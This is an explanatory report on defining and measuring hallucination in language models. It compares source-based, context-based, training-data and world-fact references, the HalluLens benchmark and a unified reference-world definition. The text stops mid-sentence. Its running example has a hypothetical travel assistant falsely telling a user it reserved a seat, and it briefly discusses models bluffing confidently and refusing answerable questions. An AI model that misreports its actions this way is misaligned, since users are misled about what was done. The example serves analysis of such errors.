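# Defining and measuring hallucination in language models: token-level and context-level accounts

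## What hallucination means and how a language model produces text

In research on artificial intelligence, hallucination usually means output that reads fluently but departs from something it should match. A chatbot hallucinates in this sense when it cites a court case that never existed, and so does a translation program when its English sentence is unrelated to the German original. Researchers agree on little beyond that. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases, found 333 records from the decade up to October 2023 that offered a definition, and concluded that no consistent one existed. Some of the disagreement is only about wording, but much of it comes from two choices that researchers have to make and often leave unstated: what to compare the output with, and how much of it to judge at a time. Both choices are easier to understand with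 some knowledge of how a model produces text.

### Predicting one token at a time

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. In the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, software picks one candidate at random in proportion to its probability. This is called sampling. The software adds the chosen candidate to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The process repeats until the model produces a special end-of-response token.

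The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. A time such as 08:25 may well be three tokens: "08", the colon and "25".

A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, varied the temperature of an older kind of network, trained on Paul Graham's essays to predict one character at a time. With the temperature close to zero, the network endlessly repeated the phrase "the same thing that was a startup". Higher temperatures gave more variety and more mistakes. Because the choice is random, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next.

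The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its neural network. Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion of them. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns facts the same way. Text about *The Origin of Species* tends to mention its author, so when asked who wrote it, a well-trained model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

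In *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a university lecture, Zhong compares such a model to a student who has memorised the whole library but may not open a book during the exam. The model's knowledge also stops at the date of its training. Nobody can simply inspect the weights to see which facts they hold. As Brunello (2026) points out in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, the available method is to ask the model questions and check the answers by hand.

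The basic loop does not check whether a statement is true. The model produces correct and invented names by the same operation, and an invented name can be quite probable if the training text held many sentences of that form but not the fact in question. Later stages of training push models towards answers that people prefer, or that software can verify, as in mathematics. But an answer that people prefer can still be false. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, in which the preferred answer is false but better than the alternative.

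### Context, retrieval and tool calls

A model's context is everything it receives when it predicts the next token. In a chat application, the context includes the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns, the user's question and whatever the model has already written in its reply. It can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Processing the context doesn't change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends.

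In retrieval, a developer connects the model to a search engine, which fetches passages related to the question and places them in the context. The model can then draw on documents that are too new or too private for its weights to reflect. It still predicts tokens, and its answer can still be wrong. In Brunello's example, a retrieved passage gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 feet), and the model answers 1,083 metres.

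An agent is a language model that can act by calling other programs, such as a calculator, a calendar or a supplier's ordering system. The model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. Outside software carries out the request and adds the result to the context as text. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the question is what else, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was designed for. The model searches for the remote and finds the program's name, Front Row. A search for "Front Row" finds no page but returns some similar titles. The model then searches for "Front Row (software)" and answers that keyboard function keys can also control the program.

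Tool calls, their results and the model's answer all sit in one sequence of tokens. A tool call differs from the rest because a program outside the model responds to it. A sentence such as "I have sent the email" is only text, and the model can produce it whether or not any program ran.

### How the word came to cover any fluent falsehood

The earliest uses of the term in computing were positive. Maleki and colleagues recount that, around 2000, computer vision researchers used "hallucination" to describe a program adding plausible pixels to sharpen a blurred image. Karpathy used the word in something close to its present sense in a 2015 post. When a network trained on Wikipedia produced a web address that did not exist, he remarked that "the model just hallucinated it".

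Histories of the term usually begin with machine translation. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), which later papers cite as Lee et al., Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material". *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) gives an example in which a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls produced English output that began "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

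The early definition included a test for hallucination, which was to change the source sentence slightly and check whether the translation changed disproportionately. The 2021 paper used a version of this test on a German–English system, inserting a common word at the start of the sentence. Of the 100 training sentences that the system had memorised most strongly, 51 produced hallucinations, compared with one of 100 others picked at random. The test involves only the source sentence and the output, not facts about the world.

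Summarisation researchers continued to judge output against the source document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) describes how they came to call a summary hallucinated if it included anything the document did not support, even if the unsupported material was true. Researchers also began to distinguish contradicting the source (intrinsic hallucination) from adding to it (extrinsic hallucination).

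*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which it describes as the most inclusive and standard definition. Later authors expanded "source" to include knowledge bases and general knowledge. Liu and colleagues find that many current papers use "hallucination" to mean fluent content that is factually wrong. Jurafsky and Martin similarly define it as factually incorrect text, especially text that invents people or facts. Neither of these definitions refers to a source. For agents, the term has been extended to actions that do not fit the instructions, the history of the task or what the agent has observed.

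Some psychiatrists and physicians dislike the term "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric word for producing incorrect details without recognising them as incorrect. That word would fit better, but Maleki and colleagues note that it keeps the link to mental illness, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for a narrower class, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The paper's example is a model that is asked about the target of the drug sotorasib and, under identical instructions, sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. "Hallucination" remains the usual term in the technical literature.

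### A running example

Suppose a travel assistant built on a language model uses a tool to look up a flight. The tool returns the flight number (XY117), the departure time (08:25), the terminal (Heathrow Terminal 5) and the number of seats left (0). The model then writes, "XY117 leaves at 08:55 from Heathrow Terminal 5, which opened in 2008. One seat is left, and I have reserved it for you." The assistant has no tool for making reservations.

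| Part of the answer | How it stands to the tool result and the facts |
|---|---|
| "leaves at 08:55" | The tool result gives 08:25 |
| "from Heathrow Terminal 5" | The tool result gives the same terminal |
| "which opened in 2008" | True, but the tool result has no opening date |
| "One seat is left" | The tool result gives 0 |
| "I have reserved it for you" | No reservation took place, and no available tool could have made one |

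Nobody would want this answer from a travel agent, but researchers who define hallucination differently would disagree about how many hallucinations it contains.

### What to compare with, and what to judge

Part of the difficulty is choosing the reference, which is whatever a judge compares the output with. Liu and colleagues imagine giving a model a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. They would be judging the same answer against different references. The opening date of Terminal 5 raises a similar problem.

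The other part is the unit being judged. It can be a token, a span (a run of consecutive tokens), an atomic claim (a single statement that a judge can assess by itself), a whole response or an action. If the travel assistant's whole answer received one label, the traveller could not learn from it that the terminal is right. Token labels can separate "Terminal 5" from "08:55", but they work poorly for "I have reserved it for you", where no individual word is wrong but the assistant made no reservation.

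Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. A token label needs a reference as much as any other label does. An annotator can underline "55" in the departure time only after looking at the 08:25 that the tool returned. Liu and colleagues observe that the detailed span labels in the FavaBench benchmark also depend on how each span relates to externally retrieved evidence. Any unit can be combined with any reference, as four of the combinations show.

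| | Compared with the context | Compared with facts about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Token or span | Does "55" match the departure time in the tool result? | Is "2008" the year the terminal opened? |
| Whole response | Does the tool result support the whole answer? | Is everything in the answer true? |

From here on, in a token-level account, individual tokens or short spans are judged, whatever the reference. In a context-level account, claims, whole responses or actions are judged against everything the model was given. The two terms are therefore not opposite ends of one scale, because "token-level" specifies only the unit, while "context-level" specifies the reference and excludes only the smallest units. A detector that marks single tokens by checking them against a retrieved document is token-level, even though it relies on the context throughout.

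A few other terms need definitions because authors use them differently. In this report, "context" means everything the model receives, and "source" means the part of the context that the output should report. Brunello uses "context" only for retrieved documents. Faithfulness is agreement with the source or the context, and factuality is agreement with established facts about the world. The travel assistant's remark about 2008 is factual, but whether it is faithful depends on how strictly one interprets "agreement".

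### Scoring detectors and annotators

Most of the experiments on hallucination compare a detector's verdicts with a set of labels that the experimenters treat as correct. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, has a detector give every token a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for likelier hallucinations, and compares the result with labels from a large model such as GPT-5. Write *F* for the set of tokens that the detector flags and *H* for the set that the labels mark as hallucinated. The usual measures are then:

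- Precision is the share of flagged tokens that the labels also mark: |*F* ∩ *H*| / |*F*|.
- Recall is the share of marked tokens that the detector flags: |*F* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|.
- F1 combines the two and is low if either is low: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

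If the labels mark eight tokens as hallucinated and a detector flags ten, including six of those eight, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is about 0.67. The same formulas work for claims or whole responses. These scores measure agreement with the labels, so any mistakes in the labels affect them.

Kappa matters most when hallucinated tokens are rare. Two annotators who each marked a tenth of the tokens at random would agree on the labels for 82 per cent of all tokens. If two annotators who mark the same proportion agree on 90 per cent, kappa is only about 0.44.

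## What the output is compared with: source, context, training data or facts

The travel assistant correctly said that Terminal 5 opened in 2008, but the tool result did not contain the date. Whether the date is a hallucination depends on whether a judge compares it with the source (here the tool result), the whole context (which also includes the list of available tools), the training data or world facts. World facts are those established by reliable evidence from outside the model, such as the airport's records.

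| Statement | Source | Context | Training data | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "leaves at 08:55" | Contradicts it | Contradicts it | Probably silent about that departure | False, if the tool is right |
| "opened in 2008" | Silent | Silent, unless someone mentioned the date | Almost certainly support it | True |
| "I have reserved it for you" | Silent | Contradicts it, as the assistant has no tool for reservations | Silent | False |

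Suppose a model outputs a correct date that appears in its training data but not in the source. The date is a hallucination if the output is compared with the source and anything the source doesn't mention counts as a hallucination, but not if the output is compared with the training data or the facts. A definition therefore needs to specify the reference and how to treat statements that the reference neither supports nor contradicts, and researchers differ on both.

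### Summaries that are true but hallucinated

The rule that unsupported statements count as hallucinations, even when the source does not contradict them, comes from research on summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span that the document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document are not counted as hallucinations.

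Maynez and colleagues divide hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document does not contain. One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One summarisation system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not confirm that Khan ever held it. Another system invented a "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic. A third dated the election to 2016, which is also extrinsic because the article gives no year. Because the date is correct, they call it a factual hallucination.

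To measure how common hallucinations were, they picked 500 articles at random from the test set of XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. For each article they collected five summaries, four from different systems and one by a BBC journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, marked the unsupported spans and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

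| Author of the summary | Intrinsic (%) | Extrinsic (%) | Either (%) | Faithful or true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| Transformer with pretraining | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not assessed |

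The journalists' summaries contained hallucinations about as often as the systems' summaries, because XSum uses each article's introductory sentence as its summary, and journalists often put facts there that they do not repeat in the body. A high rate of hallucination in this sense need not mean a high rate of error. The rate of intrinsic hallucination distinguishes the journalists' summaries from the systems' much better.

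In a second study, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true, and found that most were not. The pretrained transformer did best, but only 7.8 per cent of its summaries were both hallucinated and true, about a tenth of all its hallucinated summaries. The proportion of true additions may be somewhat higher, because the annotators judged whole sentences. For example, the system that correctly supplied "2016" also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which made its sentence false. The annotators agreed more closely on whether summaries were true (kappa between 0.88 and 0.91) than on which words were hallucinated (between 0.67 and 0.73).

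Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve a summary, just as a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game, but they acknowledge that other researchers want no additions at all. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) separates whether the source supports an entity, such as a name, from whether the entity is factual. It uses four labels for the entities in a summary: non-hallucinated, factual hallucination, non-factual hallucination and intrinsic hallucination.

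### From the source to the facts

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defines them differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, the date 2021 in a summary is an intrinsic hallucination. If an article about COVID-19 vaccines does not mention China, a claim in the summary about Chinese trials is extrinsic, whether or not the trials took place. Under these definitions, "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" would seem to be extrinsic, because its source article does not contradict it.

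The survey also shows that "source" means different things in different tasks. In summarisation it is a document. In data-to-text generation it is the data, such as a table of basketball results that a system turns into a match report. In dialogue it can be the earlier conversation, external knowledge or both. In research on question answering, it is often world knowledge, so a researcher who defines hallucination as output "unfaithful to the source" can end up checking answers against the facts.

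The words "faithfulness" and "factuality" have the same problem. The survey notes that some researchers treat the input document as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing. It recommends distinguishing them, as Maynez and colleagues do.

In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) treat facts about the world as a separate reference for checking output. They do so because people ask language models open-ended questions, often without giving them a document to summarise, and most hallucinations are then factual errors. They divide hallucination into two main types.

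A factuality hallucination is output that departs from real-world facts. It can contradict them, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. It can also be a fabrication that nobody can verify, as when a model claims that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

A faithfulness hallucination is output that departs from the user's input or contradicts its own logic. A model departs from the instruction if it answers the question "What is the capital of France?" when the user asked for a Spanish translation of it. It departs from the context if it places the origin of the Nile in some mountain ranges when the context places it in the Great Lakes region. It contradicts its own reasoning if it correctly reduces 2*x* + 3 = 11 to 2*x* = 8, then concludes that *x* = 3.

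One statement can belong to both types. The travel assistant's "08:55" conflicts with the context and, if the tool is right, with the facts. The opening date of Terminal 5 is harder to classify. It is true, so it is not a factuality hallucination, but it adds to the context, and Huang and colleagues illustrate context inconsistency with a contradiction. The 2020 category of factual hallucination therefore has no obvious place in their scheme.

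*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into three types. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied, as when a summary of a text about a friend named Hill calls the friend Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts something the model wrote earlier, as when an answer about the head of the NBA begins with Adam Silver, the current commissioner, and later refers to Stern, a former one. "Context" here means only the model's earlier output, not everything the model received. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established knowledge, as when a model names the wrong mother for King Afonso II of Portugal. According to *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), Huang and colleagues' faithfulness type combines the input- and context-conflicting types and adds logical inconsistency.

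Zhang and colleagues count everything that nobody can verify as fact-conflicting, because they want a clear standard that people can apply. They admit that this rule has odd results. For example, an idea for a research paper is unverifiable but can be sensible. They also point out that no authoritative body of knowledge exists to serve as the reference, and that choosing a suitable one for a given question can be hard.

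### HalluLens and the case against facts as a reference

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue that this expansion was a mistake. Three of them, Yejin Bang, Ziwei Ji and Pascale Fung, were also authors of *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Hallucination is inconsistency with knowledge that the model had access to, in its training data or its input.
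2. Factuality is correctness by a standard outside the model. That standard can be hard to define and even controversial, whereas the standard for hallucination can be defined relative to the model itself.
3. A model can fail by either standard without failing by the other.
4. The remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when uncertain hallucinates less but knows no more, while retrieval gives it additional knowledge.
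5. Researchers should therefore measure the two separately, and an answer that agrees with the training data is not a hallucination, even if it is false.

They illustrate the third premise with the Olympics. A model with training data up to September 2023 answers that the most recent Summer Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024 this was wrong, because Paris had held the 2024 Games. The answer still agrees with the training data, so they call it a factual error rather than a hallucination. If a model answers Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, it hallucinates. In another example, a document in the context places the 2024 Games on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

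Bang and colleagues call the Paris answer intrinsic, meaning inconsistent with the input context, and the Cape Town answer extrinsic, meaning inconsistent with the training data. They describe these categories as aligned with the earlier survey, but their definition of "extrinsic" is very different. The survey classed a model's recital of private email addresses from its training data as hallucination because the addresses were not in the source. Under the new definition, a model that accurately repeats its training data is not hallucinating extrinsically. The survey also counted the opening date of Terminal 5 as extrinsic, but under the new definition it is not extrinsic if the training data gave the date. It could still be intrinsic, because Bang and colleagues' explanation of that term includes content that the input does not support.

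### The three tasks

For intrinsic hallucination, HalluLens uses three existing benchmarks. One is a leaderboard for summaries, on which GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of only 1.5 per cent in December 2024. HalluLens adds three tests of its own for extrinsic hallucination. Software generates new questions for each evaluation, so developers cannot train a model on the answers.

PreciseWikiQA consists of 5,000 short questions that a language model writes from Wikipedia pages, such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" The pages range from obscure to prominent. Another model judges whether each response is a refusal and, if not, whether it is correct. Bang and colleagues assume that the answers are in the training data, so they score a refusal as a failure, but not as a hallucination. If *r* is the share of questions that a model refuses and *h* is the share of its attempted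 answers that are wrong, then:

- correct answers as a share of all questions = (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)
- wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − *r*)*h*

The headline hallucination rate is *h*, which leaves refusals out.

In LongWiki, models must write at least a paragraph on subjects such as the effects of a cyclone on the island of Réunion. Software splits each answer into claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that the passages support. Recall is the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32, which prevents a model from scoring well with one safe sentence. In the conference version of the paper, Bang and colleagues report that the software's final verdicts matched human judgements in 76.8 per cent of cases, so small differences between models on this test may not mean much.

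The questions in NonExistentRefusal are about things that do not exist. Some are species and medicines whose names combine parts of real names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". Others are shops, events and products that language models made up. The right response is a refusal, and the score is the false acceptance rate, the share of responses in which the model treats the invented thing as real.

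Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. These are five of them:

| Model | Refused (%) | Wrong when it answered (%) | Correct overall (%) | LongWiki F1 (%) | Accepted invented things (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 75.8 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 62.0 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 51.0 | 13.2 |
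| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 | 46.1 | 86.4 |

The first three columns of figures come from PreciseWikiQA. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, but it also gave wrong answers to about 43 per cent of all the questions, compared with about 12 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama's rate was lower because it refused to answer more than half the questions, although it presumably had the relevant pages in its training data. HalluLens treats refusals separately, which is a strength because a single accuracy score would hide this difference.

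The test with invented things is less clear. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that it measures failure to abstain and does not directly identify fabricated statements. Bang and colleagues mention that the Gemma models refuse to discuss any medicine, real or invented. Those refusals are therefore not evidence that the models recognised the invented names.

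### Does the argument hold?

The Olympics examples establish the third premise by showing that an answer can be outdated without being invented, or true without following the document. This is a good reason to measure the two failures separately, but it does not show which one should be called "hallucination". That depends on the first premise, which is a definition that Huang and colleagues would not accept.

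The second premise is the weakest. Bang and colleagues prefer the training data as a reference partly because the facts can be difficult to establish. But the training data, though easy to define as a reference, is very hard to consult. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, and even its developer would struggle to search trillions of tokens for anything that supports a given claim.

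HalluLens gets round this by using Wikipedia as a substitute, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. Agnimo and colleagues, who adopt the same definitions, call Wikipedia a proxy. The assumption is reasonable, and if Wikipedia supports a claim, the training data probably do too. But the model may have learned a claim that Wikipedia doesn't support from another source, such as a newspaper or a forum. The limitations section of the conference paper mentions the focus on English and on extrinsic hallucination, but not that the training data may support claims missing from Wikipedia.

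The substitution also brings back the reference that Bang and colleagues wanted to remove, since checking an answer against Wikipedia is a common way of checking whether it is true. They report that SimpleQA, an existing factuality test that takes around 80 per cent of its questions from Wikipedia, ranks models similarly to PreciseWikiQA. They consider SimpleQA usable as a rough test of hallucination if researchers look at the share of attempted answers that are wrong. In practice, then, tests of hallucination and factuality differ mostly in their questions and in how refusals are treated. Bang and colleagues exclude FreshQA, for example, because its questions cover recent events that a model's training data may not include.

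Another difficulty is that training data contradict themselves. Bang and colleagues reply that support from any part of the data is enough, so a controversial statement is not a hallucination if some training text backs it. If conflicting texts lead a model to produce a statement that none of them supports, that statement is a hallucination.

The reply is consistent, but it means that many false answers don't count as hallucinations. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that names Edison as the inventor of the light bulb because its training data often repeat this misconception. They count the answer as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues' definition does not, and they exclude TruthfulQA, a well-known benchmark built around common misconceptions, for this reason. But if a question about the light bulb came up in their own benchmark, PreciseWikiQA, the judge would compare the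 answer with Wikipedia and mark it as a hallucination. The benchmark can therefore count answers as hallucinations even when they don't meet the definition.

Training data can also be too strict a reference. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) classifies even a correct statement as a factual hallucination if no training text supports it. In its notation, a statement *s* is hallucinated if *x* ⊭ *s* (*s* does not follow from *x*) for every training text *x*. Read literally, the formula would count a model's correct conclusion as a hallucination if it followed only from facts in two separate documents combined.

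The most practical objection is that an answer can agree with the training data and still mislead the user. Suppose an airline moved its flights to another terminal after the model's training ended, and the travel assistant named the old terminal without looking it up. A traveller who relied on that answer could miss the flight. Huang and colleagues count outdated answers as hallucinations, and a company that wants to know how often its assistant misleads people should count them too.

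Bang and colleagues treat outdated answers as failures of factuality that need their own tests and remedies, and do not claim that they are harmless. The distinction is useful to developers, who can fix an outdated terminal by making the assistant look it up, whereas an assistant that invents a terminal may need training to admit that it does not know. However, the remedies overlap. Retrieval can also prevent invented answers about obscure subjects, and a model that takes account of its cut-off date could decline to say which Olympics were the latest. The distinction therefore helps diagnose what went wrong, but it is a poor basis for deciding which errors matter.

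### Who means what

The newer definition of "extrinsic", by training data, has spread, sometimes with the wrong attribution. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, attribute it to the earlier survey, which defined the term by the source. They also argue that the split between faithfulness and factuality is flawed because it would make any correct answer faithful. In their example, the context says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct. The example instead shows why the two terms are useful, because Maynez and colleagues and Huang and colleagues judge faithfulness against what the model was given and would not call that answer faithful.

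Other papers combine the terms differently. In *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a factuality hallucination can be intrinsic or extrinsic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) instead groups "intrinsic" with faithfulness and "extrinsic" with factuality, and interprets the overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still settling its categories. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) defines intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations by the cause of the error. A rate of "extrinsic hallucination" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it names the reference against which outputs were checked. Liu and colleagues include this requirement in their single definition of hallucination.

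| Term | Used by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic hallucination | Maynez and colleagues | Misuses material from the source |
| Intrinsic hallucination | *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | Contradicts the source |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Bang and colleagues | Is inconsistent with the input context |
| Intrinsic hallucination | *Unmasking Hallucinations* | Results from a mismatch between what the model learned and the facts |
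| Extrinsic hallucination | Maynez and colleagues | Adds material that the source does not contain |
| Extrinsic hallucination | *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | Makes a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Bang and colleagues | Is inconsistent with the training data |
| Extrinsic hallucination | *Unmasking Hallucinations* | Results from a lack of access to outside knowledge |
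| Faithfulness hallucination | Huang and colleagues | Departs from the instruction, the context or the output's own logic |
| Factuality hallucination | Huang and colleagues | Contradicts real-world facts, or cannot be verified against them |
| Factual hallucination | Maynez and colleagues | Is true but absent from the source |
| Factual hallucination | *Loki's Dance of Illusions* | Includes true statements that no training text supports |
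| Input-conflicting hallucination | Zhang and colleagues | Departs from what the user supplied |
| Context-conflicting hallucination | Zhang and colleagues | Contradicts what the model wrote earlier |
| Fact-conflicting hallucination | Zhang and colleagues | Contradicts established knowledge, or cannot be verified against it |

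## A single definition: reference world, view and conflict rule

Most of the definitions so far specify a fixed reference. Liu and colleagues, who published their proposal in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026, ask each researcher to specify the reference instead. They argue that the earlier definitions share one template and differ only in what they treat as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree.

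### The parts of the definition

The template has four parts, which can be filled in for the travel assistant as follows:

1. The reference world, *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*), fixes what is true. *S* is the set of possible states of the world, *H* is the set of possible histories of the interaction, and *R* is a set of rules about which combinations are possible. For the assistant, the state includes the departure time and the number of free seats, and the history includes the request and the tool call. One rule could be that a reservation exists only if a reservation program has confirmed it.
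2. The view function, *V*, selects the part of *W* that is available for a given input *x*. The assistant sees the tool result and its list of tools, but not the airline's whole database.
3. The conflict policy, *P*, settles which source wins. For example, the tool result could override anything the model learned in training.
4. The truth function, *T*(*x*, *c*), uses *W* and *P* to label each atomic claim *c* as true, false or unknown.

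Write *C*(*y*) for the atomic claims in an output *y* that a user can observe. The output hallucinates, with respect to *W* and *P*, if and only if

∃ *c* ∈ *C*(*y*) such that *T*(*x*, *c*) = false.

One false claim is therefore enough to make an answer a hallucination. The travel assistant's answer contains three, about the departure time, the remaining seat and the reservation. Its claim about the opening date of Terminal 5 is unknown if *W* holds only flight data, and true if *W* also holds the airport's history.

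A claim can also be implicit in an action. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a Submit button anyway. This is a hallucination because the action falsely implies that the button exists.

The view affects the verdict less than its place in the template suggests. In another example, a model answers from memory that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. It has no documents, so *V* is empty, but the answer is still a hallucination because *W* includes the official prize records. The view is more useful for diagnosing errors. Better retrieval would help an assistant that gives the wrong departure time without having received the tool result, but not one that received the result and still got the time wrong.

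### Sherlock Holmes under two policies

The conflict policy matters most when the context and the facts disagree. For example, a passage may place Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, while the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. If *W* contains both the passage and general knowledge, the policy changes the verdict on the claim that he has no real address, but not on the claim that he is fictional.

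| Claim | The passage wins | General knowledge wins |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | True, as the passage does not deny it | True |
| Holmes has no real address | False | True |
| Verdict on the answer | Hallucination | No hallucination |

If the model had answered "221B Baker Street", and this meant that a real person lived there, the verdicts would be reversed. If it meant only that Holmes lives there in the stories, it would be true under both policies. Stating a policy removes one source of disagreement, but the judge still has to decide what the answer means.

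Liu and colleagues recommend that researchers tell the model which policy applies. This seems fair, because a model that hasn't been told the policy can break it without being wrong about Holmes or the passage.

### False beliefs, bad plans and rewarded guesses

Liu and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for world-modelling errors, in which the model's picture of the world is wrong. They exclude planning errors and incentive errors. In a planning error, the picture is basically correct but the model chooses a poor action. In an incentive error, the model may detect its own uncertainty, but its training or prompt has pushed it to sound confident. For agents, they also exclude failures to follow instructions, in which the agent's beliefs are correct but it ignores the goal.

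On the payment form, an agent that looks for a Submit button has a false belief about the page, while one that clicks "Confirm Payment" before entering the card number may know exactly what is on the page but have planned badly.

Incentive errors are harder to separate from hallucinations. Suppose the tool had returned no seat count, and the assistant wrote "One seat is left" because its training had rewarded definite answers. If the flight was full, this is a hallucination under the formula, because the claim is false and the formula has no term for what the model believed. Yet it would be excluded as an incentive error under Liu and colleagues' prose description. They also write that a model with an excellent internal picture can still hallucinate by making overconfident statements when it sees only part of the world.

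The distinction is better for explaining what caused an output than for deciding whether it counts as a hallucination. It helps developers because a model that misreads tool results needs different training from one that bluffs, but the output alone rarely shows which of the two produced it. Other researchers focus on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Unsupported statements come out as "unknown"

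Contradictions fit the definition easily. Once the researcher sets *W* to the article, a summary that contradicts the article involves a false claim. The same is true of a wrong answer about a prize when *W* is the prize records, and of a click on a missing button when *W* is the page.

Some earlier definitions fit the template less well. The original test in machine translation compares a system's outputs for two versions of a sentence, whereas the template applies to one output at a time. Huang and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model answers a question that the user asked it to translate. Under the template, a true answer would only be a failure to follow instructions. MIRAGE-Bench, a benchmark for agents, also counts departures from the instructions as hallucinations.

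The definitions differ most on statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country in the film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. The claims about the capital are false, but the truth of the population claim is unknown because no document gives a figure. A reply that stated only the population would therefore not be a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, though summarisation researchers who follow Maynez and colleagues would mark it as one.

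HalluLens has a similar mismatch with the template. If *W* is the training data, a model's description of a made-up medicine is probably unknown rather than false, but Bang and colleagues treat it as a hallucination.

The gap affects a large share of summaries. Maynez and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the summaries in their study by their relation to the article:

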